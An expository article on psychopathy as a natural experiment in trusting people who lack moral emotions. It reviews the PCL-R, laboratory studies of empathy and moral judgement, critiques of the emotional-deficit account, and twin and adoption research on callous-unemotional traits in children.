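# Psychopathy as a natural experiment in trusting people who lack typical moral emotions

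## What psychopathy is and what it can test about trust

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that combines callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and, on most measures, impulsive and antisocial conduct. Psychologists and psychiatrists have studied it mainly in prisons and secure hospitals, though the traits also occur, usually at lower levels, in people who have never broken the law. Psychopathy bears on trust because guilt and concern for others help keep most people honest when nobody is checking. People high in psychopathy appear to have less of both, yet many can talk and behave as though they had them. Their dealings with parole boards, therapists, employers and investors therefore give some evidence of what happens when people trust someone in whom those feelings are weak.

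### From Cleckley's patients to Hare's checklist

The German psychiatrist Julius Koch introduced the word "psychopathic" in 1888, and for the next half-century his colleagues applied it to conditions as different as addiction, psychosis and intellectual disability. Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, gave it a narrower meaning in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), a book of case histories from his hospital practice. Most of the patients were men, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. Cleckley's patients reasoned clearly, had no delusions and struck visitors as friendly and at ease. Outside the ward they lied, stole and forged cheques, often for trivial gains and at a high risk of getting caught, and they walked away from work that was going well.

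Cleckley attributed this to a deep poverty of feeling, which he compared to colour blindness. The patient can repeat other people's words about love or shame and believe he understands them, because he lacks the experience that would show him he doesn't. On this account, his convincing manner may not be deliberate deception. Cleckley also thought that the consulting room was the wrong place to detect the disorder, and that a psychiatrist had to learn how the patient behaved at home, at work and in the saloon.

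He did not regard these patients as especially violent, and he included milder cases who had careers in business and medicine. Other writers of the period gave harsher descriptions. William and Joan McCord, writing about criminals in 1964, stressed guiltlessness, lovelessness and aggression. Modern measures draw on both descriptions, even though the two don't quite match.

Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, turned Cleckley's description into a rating scale for prisoners. Hare and Neumann (2009) describe the current version, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), in *Psychopathy*. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2 according to how far each applies, for a total between 0 and 40. Some assessors use only the files. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, called facets, which pair up into two broader factors. The table paraphrases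 the items and gives the most points each group can contribute.

| Factor | Facet | What the assessor rates | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | Glib charm, inflated self-worth, habitual lying, conning others | 8 |
| Factor 1 | Affective | No remorse, shallow feelings, callousness, refusal to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | Craving for stimulation, living off others, no realistic goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 10 |
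| Factor 2 | Antisocial | Poor self-control, behaviour problems in childhood, offending in youth, revoked conditional release, many types of crime | 10 |
| Neither | None | Promiscuity, many short marriages | 4 |

A man who fully had every Factor 1 trait but lived an otherwise orderly life would score 16, far below the usual threshold of 30. An offender could in principle reach 32 with no points on the affective facet, which covers remorse and empathy. Such profiles must be rare, since people who score high on one factor tend to score high on the other. But the correlation is only about .5, according to Noba's teaching module *Psychopathy*, so many people could score high on one factor and only moderately on the other. A high total mixes information about missing guilt with information about a disorderly and often criminal past.

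One antisocial item on the PCL-R bears directly on trust because it raises the scores of prisoners who have had parole revoked. Any link between PCL-R totals and later parole breaches is therefore partly a link between old breaches and new ones.

Researchers disagree about whether criminal conduct belongs in the definition of psychopathy. Some prefer a model with 13 items and three factors, which leaves out the antisocial facet. Hare and Neumann reject this model on conceptual and statistical grounds. They also object to the common practice of statistically removing one factor's influence to study the other. They argue that the factors overlap so much that it is hard to say what the remainder measures, and that a real case of psychopathy is a person high on both. That position is reasonable for a clinician, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to know what missing guilt does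 by itself, because they would need to separate the factors.

### Cut-offs, the continuum and antisocial personality disorder

North American researchers usually call a person psychopathic at a score of 30 or more. About 15% of the male offenders and 10% of the female offenders Hare described reached that level. In Europe the threshold is often 25, and *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* traces this practice through earlier Scandinavian studies. Researchers who score from files alone have also used 25 because, as *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* explains, file ratings tend to be slightly low for high scorers.

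The case for a separate European cutoff is not clear-cut. Hare and Neumann cite analyses in which a score near 30 reflected much the same level of psychopathy in European male offenders as in North American ones. Using different cutoffs affects comparisons between studies, since a prisoner who scores 27 could count as psychopathic in Sweden but belong to the comparison group in Canada.

Neither number marks a natural boundary. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) observe in *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* that most of the recent evidence points away from an all-or-none condition. Hare and Neumann agree that scores form a continuum and liken "psychopathic" to words such as "obese" or "genius", which name the far end of a scale. Researchers can therefore learn something from students and office workers who differ only modestly in these traits, as well as from prisoners with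 extreme scores. But the continuum alone does not establish that a modest difference in callousness works like a smaller dose of an extreme one.

Psychopathy is also distinct from antisocial personality disorder, the diagnosis in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. Early editions of the manual followed Cleckley. In 1980 its editors replaced his concept with a list of behaviours, such as fighting, truancy and theft in childhood followed by repeated law-breaking and irresponsibility in adulthood. They wanted criteria that two clinicians would agree on, and they considered traits like shallow feeling too hard to rate. Heilskov (2026) remarks in *The Great American Disorder* that psychopathy has been out of the official manuals for almost half a century but persists in forensic research and popular culture.

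Most people with high PCL-R scores meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but most people with that diagnosis do not have high PCL-R scores. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, put the share of people with the diagnosis who are high in psychopathic traits at one third, which they call conservative. They also point out that the DSM's fifth edition still describes psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder as synonyms. A study of people with the diagnosis is therefore mainly a study of persistent rule-breaking, and many of its participants may feel guilt normally.

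### Questionnaires for people outside prison

A PCL-R assessment requires a trained assessor, a long interview and extensive records, so it is impractical for surveying a company's employees or a lecture class. Psychologists have written several self-report scales for such surveys, but the scales differ in what they count as psychopathy.

The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale separates primary psychopathy, meaning callous and manipulative traits, from secondary psychopathy, meaning impulsive and antisocial tendencies. One of the primary items is "My main purpose in life is getting as many goodies as I can". Older clinical writing uses the same two terms for types of patient, and describes the secondary type as anxious and troubled. *Validation of the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale in Bulgarian Substance-Dependent Individuals* compared the scale with a short version of Hare's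 checklist. After adjustment for overlap among the subscales, the two primary subscales were associated with Factor 1 but not Factor 2, as one would hope.

Another questionnaire, the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, has 64 statements in its fourth edition and follows the four facets of the PCL-R. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory differs more from Hare's approach. Its 154 items yield two uncorrelated factors, fearless dominance (social confidence and calm under stress) and self-centred impulsivity. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure has 58 items on boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Its boldness items capture much of the poise Cleckley described, which the PCL-R covers only slightly. According to Noba's module, the PCL-R is closer to the cold aggressor described by the McCords than to Cleckley's agreeable patient.

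*A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy* shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its participants completed both the triarchic measure and the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, and total scores on the two correlated at .82. But the Self-Report total correlated at .72 with meanness, .63 with disinhibition and only .34 with boldness. One study of "psychopathy" can therefore give much more weight than another to confidence, a trait that many employers would welcome.

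Self-report scales for psychopathy rely on manipulative people to describe themselves. Hare and Neumann list impression management among the weaknesses of these scales, along with poor coverage of the interpersonal and emotional traits and only moderate agreement with the checklist. Ratings by other people only partly solve the problem. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* reviews studies in which self-ratings correlated with ratings by acquaintances, partners or staff at between about .23 and .62. It also describes a study of couples with a violent male partner, in which men's self-rated psychopathy predicted the violence they admitted but not the violence their partners reported. When a study measures both psychopathy and dishonesty through the same people's questionnaire answers, some of the association it finds may come from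 how those people fill in questionnaires.

### Moral emotions and the two kinds of empathy

Moral emotions are feelings such as guilt, remorse and compassion that respond to harm and wrongdoing. The prospect of guilt may stop a treasurer from stealing from a pension fund, and if he does steal, remorse may lead him to confess and repay the money. Compassion may also stop him, because he cares what would happen to the pensioners.

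Empathy can be cognitive, which means working out what another person feels or thinks, or affective, which means sharing that feeling or being moved by it. A swindler needs a lot of cognitive empathy because he has to know what his victim hopes for, but affective empathy would get in his way. People with psychopathy are usually described as having cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, though researchers still dispute how real and how general the emotional deficit is.

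An interview by Hare, quoted in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013), suggests that the two may not be clearly separate. A bank robber recalled that tellers shook or could not speak, and that one had vomited on the money. He inferred that she must have been badly upset, but said he did not know why. He had read the outward signs well enough to carry out robberies, but he had little grasp of the fear behind them. One anecdote proves little, but it helps show how someone might handle other people's feelings competently without understanding what it is like to have them.

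### Display, record and incentive

People can decide whether to trust a stranger based on the feelings the stranger shows (display), what the stranger has done before (record), or what the stranger would lose by betraying them (incentive).

At a parole hearing, board members listen to a prisoner talk about the crime and the victim, and try to judge whether the remorse is genuine. They infer that a prisoner who shows remorse feels it, and that a prisoner who feels it will behave better after release. Psychopathy casts doubt on the first inference, because a prisoner with psychopathy may show remorse without feeling it. The second inference could also fail, since even a sincere prisoner might not behave better.

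A credit check relies on an applicant's record of repaying debts, so the lender does not need to know whether defaulting would trouble the applicant's conscience. The method depends on accurate files, on borrowers being unable to escape their history by moving or changing names, and on the future resembling the past. It is also of little use for a person with no credit history.

A builder who posts a bond puts up money and forfeits it if he does not finish the work. This incentive should hold a guiltless builder as firmly as a scrupulous one, provided that he thinks ahead and cares about the loss. Psychopathic people may not meet that condition. Marsh reviews experiments in which psychopathic participants adjusted their behaviour less than others did to the prospect of punishment, whether an electric shock or lost points in a computer game. Cleckley's patients ran large risks for tiny rewards,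 so a bond would have been a poor safeguard with them. Incentives may therefore fail with some psychopathic people for reasons that have little to do with guilt.

In practice, institutions mix these grounds. Parole boards consider a prisoner's file as well as his demeanor, and a company that issues bonds checks the builder's accounts. The PCL-R procedure also mixes them, since the assessor compares what the person says in the interview with the written record.

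### What kind of experiment this is

In a natural experiment, circumstances create a difference between people that a researcher could not create for practical or ethical reasons. Marsh uses the term for patients whose brain injuries have changed their emotions. She proposes that psychopathy offers a similar opportunity to study fear, because it seems to impair some emotional systems and leave others largely intact. The same reasoning extends to trust. A researcher could not remove guilt from a random half of a group of borrowers to see who repays, but could compare borrowers who already differ in how much guilt they feel.

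The evidence bears on whether a lack of moral emotion by itself makes people untrustworthy, and on which institutions still work when that emotion is missing. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. People who feel no guilt might be less honest on average and still repay their loans under a well-designed contract. Or they might be as honest as others and still mislead every board that treats tears as evidence of remorse.

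Psychopathy is, however, a poor experiment in several respects. People are not randomly assigned to lack guilt. Marsh cites heritability estimates of 0.43 to 0.71 for callous and unemotional traits, and the genes and families that contribute to those traits may also affect schooling, temper and the chance of a steady job. A psychopathic prisoner differs from other prisoners in many ways besides lacking guilt.

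The worst of these confounds is impulsivity, because it is part of psychopathy itself. Suppose a parolee with a high score misses his appointments, starts drinking and commits a burglary. He may have felt no obligation to the board that released him, or he may have felt some but been unable to plan ahead. We can't tell which from his total score. Comparing people high on Factor 1 with people high on Factor 2 helps, though Hare and Neumann's warning about what such comparisons isolate still applies.

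The ratings are also partly circular. Assessors infer a lack of remorse from what the person says and, in part, from what the person has done, so some of the evidence for the missing feeling is also the evidence for the bad conduct.

Finally, much of the research on psychopathy is based on men in prison. Chinchilla and colleagues say that most of the studies they reviewed had male or mostly male participants, and that most took place in North America. Prison samples are unlikely to include callous people who kept their promises out of self-interest, so a lack of guilt may look more damaging than it is. They also leave out callous people who cheated and never got caught, which makes the institutions those people cheated look better than they were.

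## Laboratory studies of empathy, guilt and moral judgement

Psychopathy can serve as a natural experiment on trust only if people who score high on it feel less guilt and concern than others. Clinicians since Cleckley have thought they do, based largely on interviews and case histories. Psychologists have since looked for the deficit in laboratory studies that ask people high in psychopathy to classify wrong acts, settle moral dilemmas, recognize facial expressions and watch other people's emotions. The differences are mostly small, and some of the best-known results have not held up.

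### Moral rules and conventions

James Blair, a British psychologist, proposed one of the most cited accounts of what goes wrong in psychopathy. In his view, negative emotions teach people what to avoid. A boy who hits his sister sees her cry, feels bad about it and comes to think of hitting as wrong. A boy who is hardly troubled by her tears may learn to say that hitting is wrong, but it will matter little to him. The metaphor that psychopaths know the words but not the music, which describes this view, is quoted by the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (2020).

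In 1995 Blair tested the idea with a task that developmental psychologists had used with children. The experimenter describes a wrong act and asks whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three can tell which acts depend on authority and which don't. They accept talking in class if the teacher permits it, but they object to hitting and hair-pulling whatever the teacher says. Someone who has learned moral rules only as rules should treat both kinds of act alike.

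Blair's participants were psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of "psychopathic disorder", according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*. Levy reports that they did blur the line between moral and conventional offences, but surprisingly, they tended to call every offence wrong, no matter who allowed it. Blair's theory can accommodate this, because a person who doesn't see what is special about hitting has no reason to set it apart from talking in class. But detained patients who hope to go home may also condemn everything because they have little to gain by telling a psychologist that some rule-breaking is fine.

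Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make strategic answers harder. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners told moral offences from conventional ones, but some facets of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded only that the evidence is too thin to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. The facet results suggest that some difficulty with the distinction may remain. But Blair's sample was small, and a large deficit should still appear when the format discourages prisoners from condemning every act equally.

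*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) raises two further doubts about this line of research. The studies used scenarios written for children, so nobody knows how psychopathic adults would judge scenarios written for adults. The adults in these studies also called most acts forbidden, while juveniles with psychopathic traits called most acts permissible, and it is unclear why one emotional deficit would lead to opposite mistakes at different ages.

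### Sacrificial dilemmas

Cima and colleagues used harder moral problems. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander could save them by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead or, in another version, by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find the push harder to accept, although both acts sacrifice one person to save five. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe, have trouble with social emotions such as guilt and embarrassment, and they endorse harms like the push more often than other people. If psychopathic people lack the same emotions, they should answer as these patients do.

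Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic men in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 healthy men. All three groups endorsed impersonal harms, like the switch, more often than personal ones, like the push, and they did not differ significantly on either kind. They also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about everyday morality, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. But the psychopathic men seemed to react less emotionally. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly during a standard stress test, while it did in both comparison groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

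The experiment tested only the claim about knowledge, and the researchers inferred the indifference from the men's crimes and weak emotional reactions. Fourteen men are also too few to settle the claim about knowledge. Eleven of the dilemmas involved harming one person directly to benefit others, and in eight of them the psychopathic men said yes more often than the comparison groups. In four the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues discounted these gaps because answers varied widely within every group. That is a fair reason not to claim a difference, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate one.

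The wording of the question may also matter. Cima and colleagues, in their Dutch study, asked people what they would do ("Would you?") and found no difference linked to psychopathy. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* asked that question separately from whether the act is acceptable, and found that psychopathic traits made a difference only to the choice. This fits the idea of people who know the rule and ignore it, but it is hard to reconcile with the Dutch result.

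*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study of American workers in which some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differ from others only because they misunderstand society's rules, psychopathy should relate to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that misunderstanding and different personal standards both play a part. The slogan that psychopaths know but don't care may therefore slightly overstate how well they know society's rules.

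A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, with 4,376 participants. Larsen reports that they found subtle differences which were "by no means robust", and that they could not rule out that psychopathic people judge much as others do. *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests why studies of sacrificial dilemmas have produced conflicting findings. In its data, the four facets of the PCL-R had contrasting associations with moral decisions. Opposite associations can cancel out in a total score, so a null result may conceal them. However, testing four facets gives a researcher four chances of a false positive, so the same pattern would need to appear in other samples before it could be strong evidence.

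Defenders of the emotional account argue that trolley problems are the wrong test. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, such dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything about the victim. In that study, members of the public judged causing physical harm and causing emotional distress separately, and psychopathy did affect their judgements about frightening people. On this view, a man could give the ordinary answer about the footbridge and still see little wrong with terrifying someone who owes him money. But participants who scored high on psychopathy also reported threatening and bullying people more. Some of them may have called such conduct acceptable to excuse what they already did, in which case their judgements did not cause their behaviour.

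### Working out what other people think and feel

Moral dilemmas measure empathy only indirectly. To measure cognitive empathy more directly, psychologists give people questions with right and wrong answers about what others think and feel. In one test, participants pick the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. In another, they read a story and decide whether a character has made a social blunder. These tests measure an ability that researchers call theory of mind.

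Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tests (r = −.126). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathic traits would score below average on the tests, compared with 50 if there were no association. Other meta-analyses have found that poor performance on such tests has a correlation of about .5 with schizophrenia and .28 with major depression.

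Many researchers had expected psychopathic people to have trouble with other people's feelings but not with their thoughts and plans, since a manipulator needs to know what his target believes. Song and colleagues found no such split. The correlation was −.118 for tests about feelings and −.146 for tests about thoughts and intentions, and the difference was not significant. (Both kinds of test measure cognitive empathy.)

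This counts against the popular belief that psychopaths are unusually good at reading people. Song and colleagues suggest that some psychopathic people rely on crude guesses about what others think when manipulating them, and that this may be why their flattery can seem exaggerated or insincere. A swindler could make a living that way without much insight if he approached enough people, because he would need only a few of them to believe him.

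The estimate is less secure for offenders than for the general public. Studies in prisons, forensic units and psychiatric institutions gave a correlation of −.107, with a 95% confidence interval from −.237 to .023, so their results are compatible with no deficit. Community samples gave −.170. Most of the individual studies were also much too small to reliably detect a correlation of −.126. The typical study had about a 22% chance of detecting it, and Song and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance would require about 388 participants.

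Different psychopathic traits may be linked to different empathy deficits. PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* reports research linking callousness to weak affective empathy and little concern for others, and antisocial traits to poor cognitive empathy. Song and colleagues found a slightly different pattern, with interpersonal and affective traits more strongly associated with theory-of-mind errors. But the difference, between −.130 and −.112, is too small to support much theory. The association between callousness and low concern is also unsurprising when both are measured by questionnaire.

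### Bodily responses and instructions to empathise

Affective empathy is harder to test because responses can't be scored as right or wrong. So researchers have recorded sweating, heart rate, and activity in the facial muscles and brain while people watch others express emotion.

In *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions*, Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2022) showed 88 male prisoners six-second videos of actors whose faces changed from neutral to angry, disgusted, frightened, sad or joyful. The men named each emotion and rated how pleasant and how intense it was, while sensors recorded their heart rate, the activity of four facial muscles, and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The men's PCL-R scores had no relation to their accuracy, ratings, skin conductance or how much their hearts slowed, although the researchers had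 expected men with high scores to make more mistakes and react less.

The researchers had also hoped to measure mimicry. People often copy the expressions they see with tiny movements of their own facial muscles, which some psychologists think helps them recognise the emotion. The prisoners as a group did not mimic the faces in the videos, so the study cannot show whether psychopathy reduces mimicry. The sweating and heart-rate results have a similar weakness, since the men's bodies reacted to the videos in general but not to the emotional expressions in particular. Perhaps few people feel much when they watch an actor pose an expression. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that psychopathic prisoners can name expressions, but weak evidence about whether real suffering moves them. Deming and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people high in psychopathy reacted less while watching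 someone receive electric shocks, though they describe the wider literature as mixed.

Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested whether psychopathic offenders respond differently when asked to empathise. They scanned the men's brains while showing them short films of hands touching affectionately or hurtfully. Under ordinary viewing, the offenders showed weaker brain responses than comparison participants. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the offenders' responses moved towards normal.

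This suggests that some psychopathic people can empathise but do not do so by default. They might show empathy in a test that asks for it, yet ignore other people's distress in everyday life. For example, two robbers might both ignore a cashier's terror, although one of them would have responded to it if told to pay attention to how she felt.

A robber may be unable to feel empathy, or he may be able to but rarely do so unprompted. The difference matters to anyone who interviews him afterwards. A parole board that asks a prisoner to think about what his victim went through gives him much the same instruction as the experimenters gave. Even if he responds with real feeling, the board will not know whether he would feel anything unprompted. Treatment looks more promising if he can feel empathy, because a therapist can try to turn an occasional response into a habit.

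This interpretation is uncertain, because an instruction to empathise may make a bored participant watch more closely, and stronger activity in a brain region doesn't prove that he minds another person's pain. But it may explain why so many laboratory tests find little impairment. Asking "What is this person feeling?" directs the participant's attention to feelings, so the test may measure his ability to empathise but not whether he usually does so unprompted.

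### The argument that the deficit has failed its tests

In 2020 Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed three common claims about people who score high on Hare's checklist: that they are dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. The dispute over dangerousness depends on records of reoffending. Researchers have tested the claim about conscience in experiments like those above, and the three reviewers held that it had failed.

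Larsen, Jalava, Griffiths and Sonya McLaren followed this in 2025 with a review of empathy, which Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises. They found 66 studies that had given empathy questionnaires or emotion-recognition tests to 5,711 people rated on one of Hare's checklists. Of the 1,672 statistical results reported, 182 (about 11%) were significant. The reviewers concluded that there was little evidence of any difference in empathy, and they attributed many of the significant results to flexible analysis. Because clinicians had rated the empathy of many participants as part of an assessment, the reviewers also see a gap between what clinicians perceive and what the participants can do.

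In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed brain imaging studies of this region, which many theories of psychopathy emphasise, and they too found mostly null results.

Larsen's *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) extends the criticism to the whole diagnosis and its use in courts. Larsen's introduction to the book on Rorotoko, also titled *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", scientifically dead but still attracting new researchers. In an essay quoted in Cooperman's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (2026), Larsen writes that people with the diagnosis perform in empathy experiments in a way "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls".

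That last claim is too strong. Counting null results is a poor way to detect a small effect, because small studies usually miss small effects. If psychopathy does correlate with theory of mind at −.126, and a typical study has a 22% chance of detecting that, nearly 80% of such studies would produce null results. The 1,672 results are also not independent, since the average study contributed about 25 of them. Larsen and colleagues didn't calculate an average effect because about half of the data would have been missing or estimated, but without an average they can't show that the effect is zero.

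Their partial answer is that the studies in their review with high statistical power had a larger share of null results (89%) than those with low power (81%). A real effect should be easier to detect in studies with more power, so this pattern is evidence against a large or moderate deficit. It is weaker evidence against a very small one, because a study with plenty of power to detect a moderate effect may still have little chance of detecting a correlation near .1.

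In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, the forensic psychologist Green (2026) argues that researchers should keep the concept of psychopathy and refine how they measure it. She considers the tests too narrow. A participant gives up nothing by naming the emotion in a photograph, whereas empathy in daily life often competes with something he wants. A psychopathic person might have a basic level of empathy and switch it off whenever it gets in his way. Green also distrusts self-report questionnaires for psychopathy.

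Her point about self-interest is plausible and has some support from the instruction experiment. But if a poor score shows that psychopathic people lack empathy and a normal score shows that they can turn it on, no score could count against the theory. Its defenders relied on such tests when the results seemed to show a deficit, so they can't disregard them now. They would need experiments in which the same people face a victim's distress both with and without something to gain by ignoring it.

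In a 2020 article, Larsen takes a position between the two camps. Larsen argues that earlier theorists wrongly assumed that psychopaths have no emotions, and proposes that their emotions differ from other people's in degree. A modest emotional difference would produce modest differences in moral judgement, which is roughly what the meta-analyses found. Larsen also questions whether weaker negative emotions would always make people behave worse. Fear can lead a person to join in bullying to avoid becoming the next victim, and someone less fearful might stay out of it.

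### What remains of the natural experiment

The experiments make it unlikely that psychopathic people are, on average, much worse than others at knowing right from wrong or working out what others think and feel. High scorers seem to do slightly worse on both. A few individuals could still have a severe deficit that is hidden in the average, and studies with a few dozen participants could easily miss them. But an institution that deals with psychopathic people should generally assume that they understand its rules about as well as anyone else.

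It is far less clear how much high scorers feel. Studies of bodily responses and brain activity conflict, and none of the experiments described here measured guilt directly. Cima's participants answered questions about imaginary killings, and Deming's watched actors. Nobody in either study did something wrong and then had a chance to regret it or put it right. The case that high scorers lack remorse therefore rests heavily on questionnaires and on assessors' ratings, which are partly circular.

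A high psychopathy score doesn't establish how much guilt a person feels, which limits what the natural experiment can show. If people with high scores repay their loans as often as other borrowers, the lender can't conclude that its contracts work without guilt, because some of those people may have repaid partly out of guilt.

The doubt matters less where people trust someone because of the feelings he displays. A prisoner's tears are a good reason to release him only if prisoners who cry at their hearings behave better afterwards. Researchers can test this by comparing what prisoners show at their hearings with what they do after release, without settling how much any of them felt.

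## Studies of children with callous-unemotional traits

Prisoners assessed for psychopathy may have been in trouble for decades, so it is hard to separate their lack of moral emotions from the effects of their past. Some children already show unusually little guilt or empathy at the age of three. Researchers can study these children to see how weak moral emotions affect behaviour before prison or a criminal record also influences it, and whether parents can help.

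### How psychologists measure the traits

Callous-unemotional traits are low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion in children and adolescents. The most widely used measure is the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, according to *Factorial Structure of the Parent-Reported Version of the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits*. In the parent-reported version, a parent rates 24 statements, such as "Feels bad or guilty when he/she has done something wrong", from "not at all true" to "definitely true". Two parents don't always rate the same child alike. In *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*, Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022) compared mothers' and fathers' answers at several points in a treatment trial, and agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.78, where 1 would be perfect.

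Clinicians can also rate the traits. *Parenting Under Pressure* describes a procedure in which a clinician interviews the mother and the young person separately and scores each of four symptoms from 0 to 2.

Those symptoms come from the DSM's fifth edition, which in 2013 added a specifier (a note attached to a diagnosis) called "with limited prosocial emotions". It applies only to conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who persistently violate rules or other people's rights. *Cultivating conscience* sets out the criteria. For conduct disorder itself, a child must show at least three of 15 behaviours within a year, such as aggression, theft or running away. For the specifier, the child must also show at least two of the following for 12 months, across several relationships and settings:

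- lack of remorse or guilt
- lack of empathy
- lack of concern about performance, for instance at school
- shallow emotion

A teenager who neglects schoolwork and shows little emotion could therefore qualify for the specifier while still feeling guilty about hurting people. The specifier applies only to children with conduct disorder, so a callous child who keeps the rules would not qualify.

### Twins and adopted children

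Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first school year. They selected 612 children who scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above average on callous-unemotional traits, then examined their twins' scores. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes influence these traits, the identical twins of high-scoring children should score higher, on average, than the fraternal twins. They found a strong genetic influence, and *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the study's heritability estimate as 67%.

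The researchers then divided 444 highly antisocial children into 234 with high callous-unemotional traits and 210 without. In the callous group, genes had an extremely strong influence on antisocial behaviour, and the home environment that twins share had no influence. In the other group, genes and shared environment both had a moderate influence. The same behaviour, such as hitting classmates, may therefore have different causes in the two groups.

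A heritability of 67% means that genetic differences accounted for about two thirds of the variation in callousness among the children studied, given the homes they had. It does not mean that two thirds of a particular boy's callousness is genetic, or that he is stuck with it. If hardly any parents in the sample used a method that reduces callousness, a twin study would barely detect its effect. Viding made a similar point at the time, in remarks reported by the Progress Educational Trust: "Children are open to protective environmental influences early in life".

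Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 twin pairs from the same project between the ages of 7 and 16. Differences in the children's starting level of these traits were 76.5% heritable, but differences in how the traits changed were only 43.6% heritable. Mothers provided all the ratings, and a mother who thinks of her identical twins as alike may rate them alike. This would inflate both figures, but it would not as easily explain the gap between them.

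Studies of ordinary families cannot easily show whether parenting is one of the environmental influences. Children of harsh parents tend to be more callous, but Viding and Pingault (2016), in *Can Positive Parental Reinforcement Counter Genetic Risk for Callous-Unemotional Behavior?*, point out that parents may pass on genes that contribute both to their own harshness and to the child's callousness. They add that the child's behaviour may cause some of the harshness, because a child who shows no remorse or affection is hard to be warm to.

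Studying adopted children removes the first problem. Viding and Pingault's editorial discusses a study by Hyde and colleagues of 561 adopted children, most of whom joined their adoptive families within days of birth. The biological mothers reported their history of serious antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed many of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidying-up task and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional behaviour.

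Children whose biological mothers had been more antisocial scored slightly higher on callous-unemotional traits (standardised coefficient 0.16), although those mothers had not raised them. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more scored slightly lower (−0.19). This held after adjustment for the child's behaviour at 18 months, which partly addresses the possibility that children's behaviour affects how much praise they get. The biological mother's history predicted the child's callousness when the adoptive mother gave little praise (0.24), but hardly at all when she gave a lot (0.01).

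This is good evidence that parenting matters even when parent and child share no genes, but the effects are small and the outcome was the adoptive mother's own rating of her two-year-old. A mother who praises her child often may also rate the child more favorably on a questionnaire. Viding and Pingault add that adoptive parents are usually well resourced and highly motivated, and that the benefit may fade as children grow up. The study measured praise specifically, so it is weaker evidence about warmth in general.

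*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016) links callousness in adopted children to an inherited fearless temperament. Relatively fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless children, who then tended to become callous. Positive parenting by the adoptive mother weakened the link between fearlessness and callousness.

### Why punishment has less effect, and what may work instead

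Suppose a four-year-old boy pushes a girl off a tricycle to take it, and she cries. On Blair's theory, her crying should help teach him not to do it again. *The Moderating Role of Maternal Praise and Positivity* describes empathy for distress as an internal restraint on aggression, which callous-unemotional traits may remove. If her crying hardly bothers the boy, the restraint has to come from someone else, such as his father.

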